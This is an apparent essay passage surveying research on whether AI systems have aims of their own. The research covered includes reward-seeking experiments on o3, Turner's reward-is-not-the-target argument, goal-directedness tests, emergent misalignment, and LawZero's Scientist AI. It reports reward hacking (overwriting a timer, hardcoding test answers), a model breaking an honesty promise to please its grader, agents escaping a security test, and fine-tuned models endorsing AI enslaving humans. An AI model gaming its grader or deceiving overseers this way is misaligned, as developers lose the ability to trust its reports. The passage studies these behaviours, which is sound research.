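Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. A software designer could likewise say that a program is neutral once its user specifies how bad each kind of error would be.

This works quite well for the parcel program. It reports 0.2 for an address, and the depot manager sets the threshold according to how she weighs wasted drives against lost afternoons. A manager with the opposite view can use the same program, so the threshold gives neither of them a reason to want a different design. Kraemer and colleagues recommend leaving such settings to users where possible.

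But users can change only the settings they have. A hospital that lowered the cut-off on the health algorithm would have admitted more patients, but still in order of their predicted bills. The doctors who reviewed the scores could in principle have corrected for this, and UnitedHealth's reply relied on their doing so. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors had corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

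A prediction can also depend on how the designer scored errors in training. Suppose three patients have identical records, and next year their bills come to $1,000, $1,000 and $10,000. A program trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, $4,000. If the designer uses absolute error instead, it will predict the middle value, $1,000. Predicting the whole range of likely bills rather than one figure would reduce this dependence. But real programs learn from limited data and can't be accurate for everyone, so the designer's choice of score still affects which patients they get most wrong.

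Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He said that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that its probability is 0.2. At the delivery firm, for example, somebody had to decide that the program had learned from enough addresses to be worth using. Jeffrey's proposal can make the last step neutral between users, but not the choices that produced the probability. Once the manager has typed in her costs, the complete system includes her values too.

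### When no ranking is acceptable

So far the builder has had to choose among rankings. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some decisions about human lives every complete ranking is unacceptable. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of which we can illustrate with four imaginary populations:

| Population | People and their level of welfare |
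|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| M | 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 |
| B | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| Z | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

M seems no worse than A, because the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. B seems at least as good as M, because it is equal and nearly everyone gains. Z is better than B, because everyone in it is better off. But many people also think that A, a thousand very happy people, is at least as good as Z, a huge crowd whose lives are barely worth living. These judgements form a cycle, and no utility function can satisfy them all, because it would have to give A a number greater than itself. Learning the function from people's answers won't help if it still has to give each outcome one number.

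Eckersley recommends leaving some comparisons open, as in the incomplete preferences discussed earlier. At least two must stay open, because the others would settle a single open one. For example, if Z is better than B, B is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A. Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so their chances of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a chance of 1/4 or more of being broken.

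Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should not use objective functions in the strict sense. Some philosophers instead accept a conclusion that seems repugnant, but he thinks it irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so widely. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower others.

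It is difficult to decide what a system should do when a comparison is open. Eckersley suggests asking a person, searching for a better option or choosing at random, among other possibilities, and admits that none is ideal. A system that always settled open comparisons in the same fixed order would behave as if it had a complete ranking, like Alice with her desserts. His proposal therefore makes a practical difference only if the system settles them in some other way, and whoever chooses that way makes another value judgement.

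Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, objects to treating values as optimisation targets at all. An anthropological example is German scientific forestry, in which foresters planted trees in rows for timber and cleared the undergrowth. Yields rose at first, but the soil deteriorated and the forests later began to die. She argues that an optimiser finds the most efficient route to a measure, which rarely preserves what the measure stood for. She also argues that many values have a right amount rather than a maximum. Courage, for instance, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible.

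The first argument fits the health algorithm well. The second is weaker, because an objective function can specify a right amount. For example, a heating system can maximise −(*T* − 20)², which is highest when the temperature *T* is exactly 20 degrees. The right amount of courage in a given situation is much harder to specify, but the difficulty lies in describing it and would exist without optimisation.

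Schmer-Galunder accepts optimisation where "better" is unambiguous, such as shorter routes, lower error rates and better health outcomes, but these examples are more ambiguous than she suggests. Hillside and Riverside could disagree about which error rate to lower, and the three targets for the health algorithm led to different choices about who should get care. Even a shorter route may disturb people who live along it.

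### Shaped by values, aligned with values

Someone's values shaped a system if they influenced how it was made, whereas the system is aligned with human values if what it does fits them. Either can be true without the other. A program that picks pensioners for a fraudster to telephone may reflect his values in every line without being aligned with human values. A route planner built to save fuel may keep vans off a steep residential street, which pleases residents whom nobody at the firm had considered.

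The makers of the health algorithm had no such bad intentions. The care programme was partly meant to save money, so predicting costs was a reasonable choice. The makers' values shaped the algorithm, but its results did not fit the aim of helping the patients in greatest need.

Gabriel doubts that a system can be built first and given the right values later, a view he calls the "simple thesis", because the method of building it may limit which values fit. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, so it fits utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest happiness, more naturally than it fits theories based on rights.

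Builders also can't avoid the choice by having a system learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel points out that someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Even then, people may not act as they should, or as they would want to continue acting. The planner that learned from last year's rounds, for example, reproduced its drivers' habit of skipping breaks.

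## Do language models have aims apart from the human values they learned?

A language model learns from a large record of what people do, including books, websites and computer code, and its developers then adjust it using scores for its answers. It could pick up human aims from the text, and the scores could give it further aims that nobody wrote down. Or it might have no steady aims and only tend to answer each prompt in a way that fits.

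### Two stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text that somebody wrote. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.25, its penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.69. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. A model can predict a letter about a lost parcel more easily if it registers that the writer wants a refund, so pretraining favours models that track what people want. But the same model also has to predict the reply from the firm, whose writer would rather not pay, and it can hardly share both aims.

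In the second stage, developers score the model's answers. People may compare pairs of answers, or an automated process called a grader may score them, for example by running the model's code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Heylighen holds that models take their goals from users' prompts, but this stage might give them other goals.

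### What a reward does to a network

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that the reward used in training shapes a system but need not become what the system pursues, contrary to a common assumption. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

Suppose a delivery van takes the ring road with probability *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where *z* is a number stored in its network. Only the ring road earns a reward. After each trip on it, a simple policy-gradient method adds

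α*R*(1 − *p*)

to *z*, where *R* is the reward and α sets the size of the step. If *z* starts at 0 and both α and *R* are 1, one trip raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.71. The reward appears in the rule for changing *z*, but the van's next choice depends only on *z*. Nothing in the network has to represent the reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened decisions about rubbish, so it has no habit that would lead it to press the button. A robot that aims to clear up rubbish even has a reason not to press it, since doing so might replace that aim with another.

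Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If the robot earns a reward only at its goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. The CoinRun agent learned to run right after similar training, in which running right led to reward.

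Theorems also show that some learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume systems explore much more than real ones do. If human brains met that assumption, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, even people who had never tried it. A robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

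Other researchers objected to the essay in detail. Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden added that the two policies rarely earn exactly the same reward. For example, if a supervisor scores the robot from photographs, the robot will score higher by aiming for tidy photographs than by aiming for a tidy room whenever some of the mess is out of shot.

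Steven Byrnes sided with Turner, replying that the order of learning matters. Early in training, when finishing the task and getting reward nearly always went together, an agent might come to favour finishing, and later avoid situations that would change that preference. These positions differ over how much of the possible reward an agent actually finds in training. That depends on the system, and the meaning of "reward" can't settle it.

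The learning method matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question that followed the essay, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The van that learned by Q-learning is more likely to have had reward as its target than the one above, because it stored estimates of future reward and compared them before choosing.

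Turner revised part of his view in a later essay on reward hacking. The rubbish robot starts with no information about rewards, but a language model learns about them during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

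He also distinguishes it from finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a test straight into a program. Models often find such solutions. But when one Anthropic experiment nudged the company's model Claude towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

One reader of the later essay thought the distinction was less natural than Turner suggests, and mentioned an AI that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Another thought OpenAI's o3 aims to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns a score than to what people intended, but doubted that it would seize control of the reward itself.

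### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what a model believes. They wrote thousands of false documents about what the grader rewards, such as news articles and staff memos, and trained the model further on them.

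If the documents had described only the grader, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model that wrote code in the grader's preferred style might have inferred that users like that style too. So each set of documents also described others, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, who wanted the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped, then compared the copies to see whose preference the model follows.

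In one test, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and then finds that it can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The researchers compared an early and a late version from the same run of reinforcement learning on o3:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
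|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages using log odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for an event with probability *p*. This scale keeps a gap from looking small merely because a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. Højmark and colleagues used it for their tests of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. Further training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

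To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. They also tried it on a version they had not trained themselves, which had learned to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in this version, compared with 33 in the original model.

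Turner defines a reward optimiser as a model that would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without reward. The late o3 version comes close to this. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, although this meant leaving the task unfinished and going against OpenAI's leadership. But documents about honesty may have made every copy more honest, as Højmark and colleagues suspect, since the early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that please the grader as a means to something else. These o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people could use.

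Models have also shown signs of attention to scoring when no false documents were involved. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke out of a security test seemed driven mainly by understanding how the test scored them.

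Tests like these can fail if a model recognises them as tests. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. They had put the beliefs into the model's training partly to avoid this problem, which is worse when the prompt states what the grader wants.

### Trying less hard than it could

When a person gives a model a goal, how much does the model do to reach it? A poor result could mean that it lacks the ability or that it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by first testing each skill on its own and working out how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully. Their measure is

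GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model uses all its relevant ability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres but its towers average 16.5, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over chance and scores 0.75. Because the score is relative to ability, a model that measures poorly can still score 1, unlike on a measure that counts only success.

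The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging four readings halves that error. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and all of them took fewer readings when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and then started building without doing so.

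Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a broadly similar order on a separate test of whether they rebuilt a fallen tower. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. So the scores seem to reflect a fairly stable tendency and not just skill.

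The source of that tendency is less clear. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and taking ten readings of each block conflicts with that. A model that stops measuring may therefore be following another learned aim, or it may have no other aim and lose track of this one. The experiment can't show which, because it measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt.

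Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) studied such effects in five models by asking how motivated each was, from 0 to 100, to do various tasks. The ratings were consistent when they asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. Coding tasks tended to score high, and counting to a billion scored low. When a model later had to choose one of two tasks to carry out, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher.

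When Nahum and colleagues then told the models they would earn $1,000 for completing a task, the models became more likely to choose it. A model has no obvious use for $1,000, but it was trained on a lot of text about people who do. Its response looks like a human pattern of motivation without the human need behind it. The ratings predicted performance only moderately, with correlations of about 0.33 to 0.41, and Nahum and colleagues don't take them as evidence that the models feel anything.

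### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for aims in a model's mistakes and internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than an accidental feature of the layout.

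When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of all moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

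Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal. Their explanation is plausible but untested. If they are right, the key resembles the right-hand side of CoinRun's levels, except that the model learned the connection by reading rather than playing.

They also trained small programs, called probes, to read the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They recovered the walls imprecisely but usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map that the probes recovered. An observer who saw only the moves might have attributed these errors to a weak aim rather than a poor internal map.

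Another probe tried to recover the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the maze and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. At best, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), so the model's internal activity contains traces of a plan. Longer sequences were easier to recover before the model reasoned than after, perhaps because reasoning shifts its activity towards the next move.

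A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity between runs in which the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they copied the activity in every layer at once. They therefore have good evidence that the model contains a map and rough plans, but not of how these produce its behaviour. The prompt also specified the goal square, so only the model's tendency to move towards the key hints at an aim that nobody had given it.

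### Preferences with and without a pattern

Other researchers have looked for aims by asking models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit a single utility function, and report that more capable models have more coherent preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes their method. They collected choices between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes in 23 models, and treated each outcome's utility as varying randomly around an average. The probability of choosing *A* over *B* is then

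P(*A* over *B*) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is the average utility, σ is its spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose all the outcomes have the same spread, and a model chooses *A* over *B*, and *B* over *C*, 84% of the time each. Each gap is then one unit on the formula's scale, since Φ(1) is 0.84. The gap between *A* and *C* should be two units, so the model should choose *A* over *C* about 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its choices don't fit the formula.

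Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences stayed coherent when they translated the questions into seven languages, relabelled the options or put irrelevant text before the question. But a coherent ranking doesn't show that a model will act on it, since the model could have learned an orderly set of answers from people who care about the outcomes.

Other studies have found less consistency. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites research in which models' answers to questionnaires changed with the language, the order of the questions or the answer format allowed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports on 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term options. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, while others' barely moved. The order of the options also affected choices.

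Order effects can easily mislead a researcher. If the researcher alternates the order of two outcomes, a model that always takes the first option will choose each outcome half the time and so look indifferent between them. A shopper who always takes the left-hand tin is indifferent between the tins, but the model may have no preferences of any kind.

Inconsistent choices can also come from several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model can contain more than one. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of these rankings:

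| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | *A* | *B* | *C* |
| Two | *B* | *C* | *A* |
| Three | *C* | *A* | *B* |

It will then choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*, each two-thirds of the time. No single utility function can produce this cycle, although each ranking is consistent on its own. An investigator who insisted on a single set of aims would therefore find none, but might find all three by looking for three.

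People also change their answers when the wording changes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with those revealed by their choices. It uses reworded prompts familiar from psychology, which describe a treatment as either saving some people or letting others die. A model that responds to such wording may be copying a human weakness, but that probably doesn't explain why a model would prefer whichever option is labelled "A".

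*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, October 2026) points to more stability. It examined nine open-weight models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly when the researchers repeated a question, and remained stable when they changed the wording and order. But the models disagreed widely with one another, even about the most probable answers, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Stable answers about restaurants need not indicate an aim, since models don't use restaurants.

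### Insecure code and ordinary conversations

A small amount of extra training can change a model's apparent values far beyond the subject of that training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

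In the same study, the hostile answers almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the assistant wrote the same kind of code. So the code alone didn't cause the hostility. The model seems to have generalised from the kind of character who would secretly write such code, and its pretraining text included many such characters.

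Højmark and colleagues cite later studies in which training models to exploit the graders that score them also increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Developers can reduce this effect by telling the model during training that they want it to exploit the grader, so that doing so no longer means defying them. This only partly works, and can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

Most users see milder behaviour. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed 308,210 conversations in which Claude's answers involved some judgement. The researchers used Claude to identify 3,307 values in these answers. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were common. In 28% of the conversations, Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed, and in 3% it strongly resisted them. The values Claude expressed also varied with the subject. In relationship advice, for example, it often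 stressed healthy boundaries.

These are recognisably human values, and the developers had trained Claude to express several of them. But the study records what Claude wrote, mostly in situations where trying to help and trying to please a grader would have led to the same answer. The tests on o3 were informative because the two aims led to different answers.

### Three readings of the evidence

A model may have borrowed its values from people, acquired aims from the scores used in training, or have no stable aims. These readings lead to different predictions:

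| Test | Borrowed human values | Aims created by training | No stable aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a question | Answers shift roughly where people's would | Answers hold in situations like those in training | Answers shift with incidental details |
| Continue reinforcement learning | The model's values change little | The model favours whatever earned the score more strongly | Performance may improve, but with no consistent aim |
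| Set the grader against the user | The model does what people would think right | The model sides with the grader | The result depends on the wording |

Values learned from people explain the pull of the $1,000, perhaps that of the useless key, and why Claude's values in conversation look so familiar. They are a weaker explanation for the disagreement between models that Huang and Diggans found, because models that learned from much the same human writing might be expected to agree more. People disagree too, so each model could have learned a different selection of their preferences. That difference would still need a cause, and differences in training are an obvious candidate.

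The o3 results are the best evidence that training creates aims. The early and late versions came from the same run and shared their pretraining, but the late version, which had received more reinforcement learning, responded far more to what it believed the grader rewarded. However, people also write what they think an examiner wants, and o3's pretraining text presumably included descriptions of students who do this. Pretraining may have supplied the pattern and reinforcement learning made it dominant. Similarly, a few thousand examples of insecure code seem to have brought out a hostile character that GPT-4o had already learned from its pretraining text.

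The view that models have no stable aims is consistent with their choices changing when the options are reordered, and it is a good reason to distrust a single answer to a hypothetical question. It can't easily explain why later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader on average across 14 evaluations, or why the models Everitt and colleagues tested ranked in roughly the same order from task to task. A model could have a stable aim when writing code, which developers have trained it heavily to do, but none when asked to rank 500 outcomes it has never had to bring about. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

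For coding tasks, there is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model an aim that conflicts with what its developers want. The aim still comes from people, who built the grader and decided to train on its scores. But when the late version of o3 broke its promise to finish a task, it was not following the supervisor's wishes or what it had learned about the wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

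## Can a capable AI be built without aims of its own?

Training gave the late version of o3 an aim that its developers didn't want. They could try to train in a better one, but some researchers would rather build a capable system that has no aims. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, works on the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. A program that only makes predictions might be able to do this, but a route planner can't, because it has to rank routes to choose one.

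### What a predictor is trained to do

The delivery firm's parcel program estimates the probability *q* that an address will be empty. Suppose its penalty in training is −ln *q* if the house turns out to be empty and −ln(1 − *q*) if somebody is in. If 20% of such houses are empty, the average penalty is

−0.2 ln *q* − 0.8 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = 0.2. Training therefore pushes the program towards accurate estimates, and the penalty treats empty and occupied houses alike. Once the firm starts using the program, the penalties stop. Nothing in its training has favoured a world with more people at home.

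In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They say a classifier trained on an ordinary accuracy score has no goal, but one trained on a score that gives one class double weight has a preference. If the firm doubles the penalty for missing an empty house, the best estimate for the same address rises from 0.2 to 0.33. But this is only a preference for an answer, since the program still does nothing to make the house empty.

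An online essay, *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, sets two conditions for a system to count as goal agnostic. First, the system has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it. Any utility function that describes it covers only which outputs follow from which inputs. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. An optimiser with a replaceable goal, like the route planner, doesn't qualify, because it always pursues whichever goal is in place.

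The essay explains the second condition with a machine that has a two-position switch. One position runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the other runs DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The machine meets the first condition, since turning it on doesn't commit it to any preference about the world, but a random flick of the switch gives DevilBot half the time. The prompt of a language model that only predicts text is also a kind of switch. In the essay's hypothetical, it has 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which gives DevilBot.

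People don't choose prompts at random, though. Someone who wants DevilBot can look for it, and the essay's definition doesn't require the search to be difficult. Goal agnosticism therefore describes what a system does by default, and people may still be able to make it do something else. Developers also seldom stop at training a model to predict text. Bengio and colleagues don't regard a model trained only to predict human text as goal-directed, but they say that later training on people's ratings typically makes it goal-directed.

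### How Scientist AI would work

Even a pure text predictor learns from text written by people who had aims, and it may imitate them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would try to explain what people write instead of continuing it. One part, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could account for the data. The other, the inference machine, averages over these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is right.

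Each theory's weight depends on its prior probability and on how probable it makes the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory, so simpler theories start ahead. Suppose the van has been late on several Thursdays, and there are two theories:

| | A market blocks the road | The driver stops for lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Relative prior (the first theory is two bits shorter) | 4 | 1 |
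| Relative probability of the records | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the total weight | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the van is late next Thursday | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The inference machine should then answer 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. Real questions involve too many theories to add up, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. The world model could generate extra cases for the network to practise on, much as AlphaZero practised by playing against itself.

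Scientist AI would also distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". It observes that someone wrote X and treats the truth of X as one possible cause. If a driver writes that the market held her up, the market may have delayed her, or she may have wanted an excuse. The system can estimate the probability of each explanation, so it can model people who lie without lying itself.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the system to have no preferences over outcomes. Its training data are fixed, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the prior, so the system has nothing to choose. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a goal from one to the next. A theory with a hidden agenda would also be longer and therefore have a lower prior probability, by a factor of 1,024 for ten extra bits.

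The second reason holds fully only for a perfectly trained system. A real network makes errors, and a pattern in those errors could serve an aim. A question with an impossible premise also has no single correct answer, so Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject it.

### The safety case of 2026

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the nonprofit had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives a mathematical argument for the design's safety. The paper specifies the properties the predictor and its training must have, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm for sorting the training data into facts and claims,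 which is an essential step.

Its central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences.

A predictor could nevertheless acquire a harmful aim by accident. Under the paper's assumptions,

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

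*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training score, and *C* limits how many times training can multiply that share. With made-up values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and *C* to be small because training never rewards this.

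The argument depends mostly on *C*. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because it rewards accuracy. But training can also strengthen traits that happen to accompany what it rewards, as it did when the CoinRun agent learned to run right. The paper allows for such accidents and assumes that they stay limited. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee" and says that the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

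*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents, and questions whether an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design partly addresses the second doubt because its predictor forecasts the effects of its own published answers, but those effects raise another problem.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

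Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail. If the estimate is 95%, so many customers withdraw their money that the bank does have a 95% chance of failing. If the estimate is 40%, most customers stay, and the chance is 40%. Both forecasts are accurate. But under the penalty used for the parcel program, the first receives an average penalty of 0.20 and the second 0.67, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system trained on the results of its own forecasts could learn to make the bank fail, even though it is trained only for accuracy.

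In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking a predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the predictor's incentive to influence events through its forecast, but the forecast may be wrong once it is published. The 2026 version of the proposal treats publication as an action whose effects the predictor estimates, and keeps those effects out of its training. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code picks one using explicit criteria that people can inspect.

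This is a good answer to the worry about hidden incentives. But somebody has to write the criteria, and choosing the 40% forecast because it spares the bank is a value judgement. The developers would also have to avoid keeping whichever version forecast best after release, since that would reward steering. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to select predictors this way, but customers would do much the same by moving to the forecaster with the best record.

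They also use an example to show how much their formal definition of consequence-invariance constrains a predictor. A marker moves along a line one step at a time, and the predictor's forecast affects its direction. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right comes true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give. The definition also requires forecasts at mirror-image positions to mirror each other, so if the predictor gives 1/4 at position 2, it must give 3/4 at position −2.

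A predictor that meets this condition can't steer the marker towards 5 from every position, because it would have to favour steps to the right at both 2 and −2. It can still steer towards 0, as the two forecasts just mentioned do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't protect against this.

### A predictor inside an agent

Suppose a predictor estimates that a van's journey will take 58 minutes by the ring road, 64 through the town centre and 95 through the estates. The predictor has no preference among them. If a programmer adds one line of code that sends the van down the route with the lowest estimate, the whole system becomes a route planner that aims to save time, although the predictor inside it hasn't changed.

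The same can happen with Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The loop would plan and act towards the goal even if Scientist AI itself had no preference about it.

The *FAQ* on goal agnosticism makes a similar distinction between a simulated chess player and the text predictor that simulates it. A strong predictor could beat people at chess if its prompt called for the moves of a superhuman player. According to the *FAQ*, the simulated player has preferences about the board, while the predictor would complete a conversation about laser guns just as readily. This distinction matters for what the predictor does when nobody has asked for chess. It would not help someone whom the simulated player was harming, and the *FAQ* concedes that a strong predictor conditioned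 to produce only disastrous sequences will cause disaster.

Its author expects few users to turn predictors into single-minded maximisers. A strong optimiser exploits any gap between its target and what its user cares about, so the results are often useless, and users will notice. This is a reason not to optimise too hard, but it isn't an argument against agents in general. For example, a delivery firm that could have a program run the whole round won't want to read its advice on each of 60 addresses.

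Agents may therefore outcompete tools that wait for a person to act. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the pressure on companies to make profits and on countries to gain military advantage, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about ten quadrillion dollars. But they argue that some valuable work doesn't need an agent. For example, their system could suggest the scientific experiments likely to be most useful for working out which theory is right, and people could carry them out.

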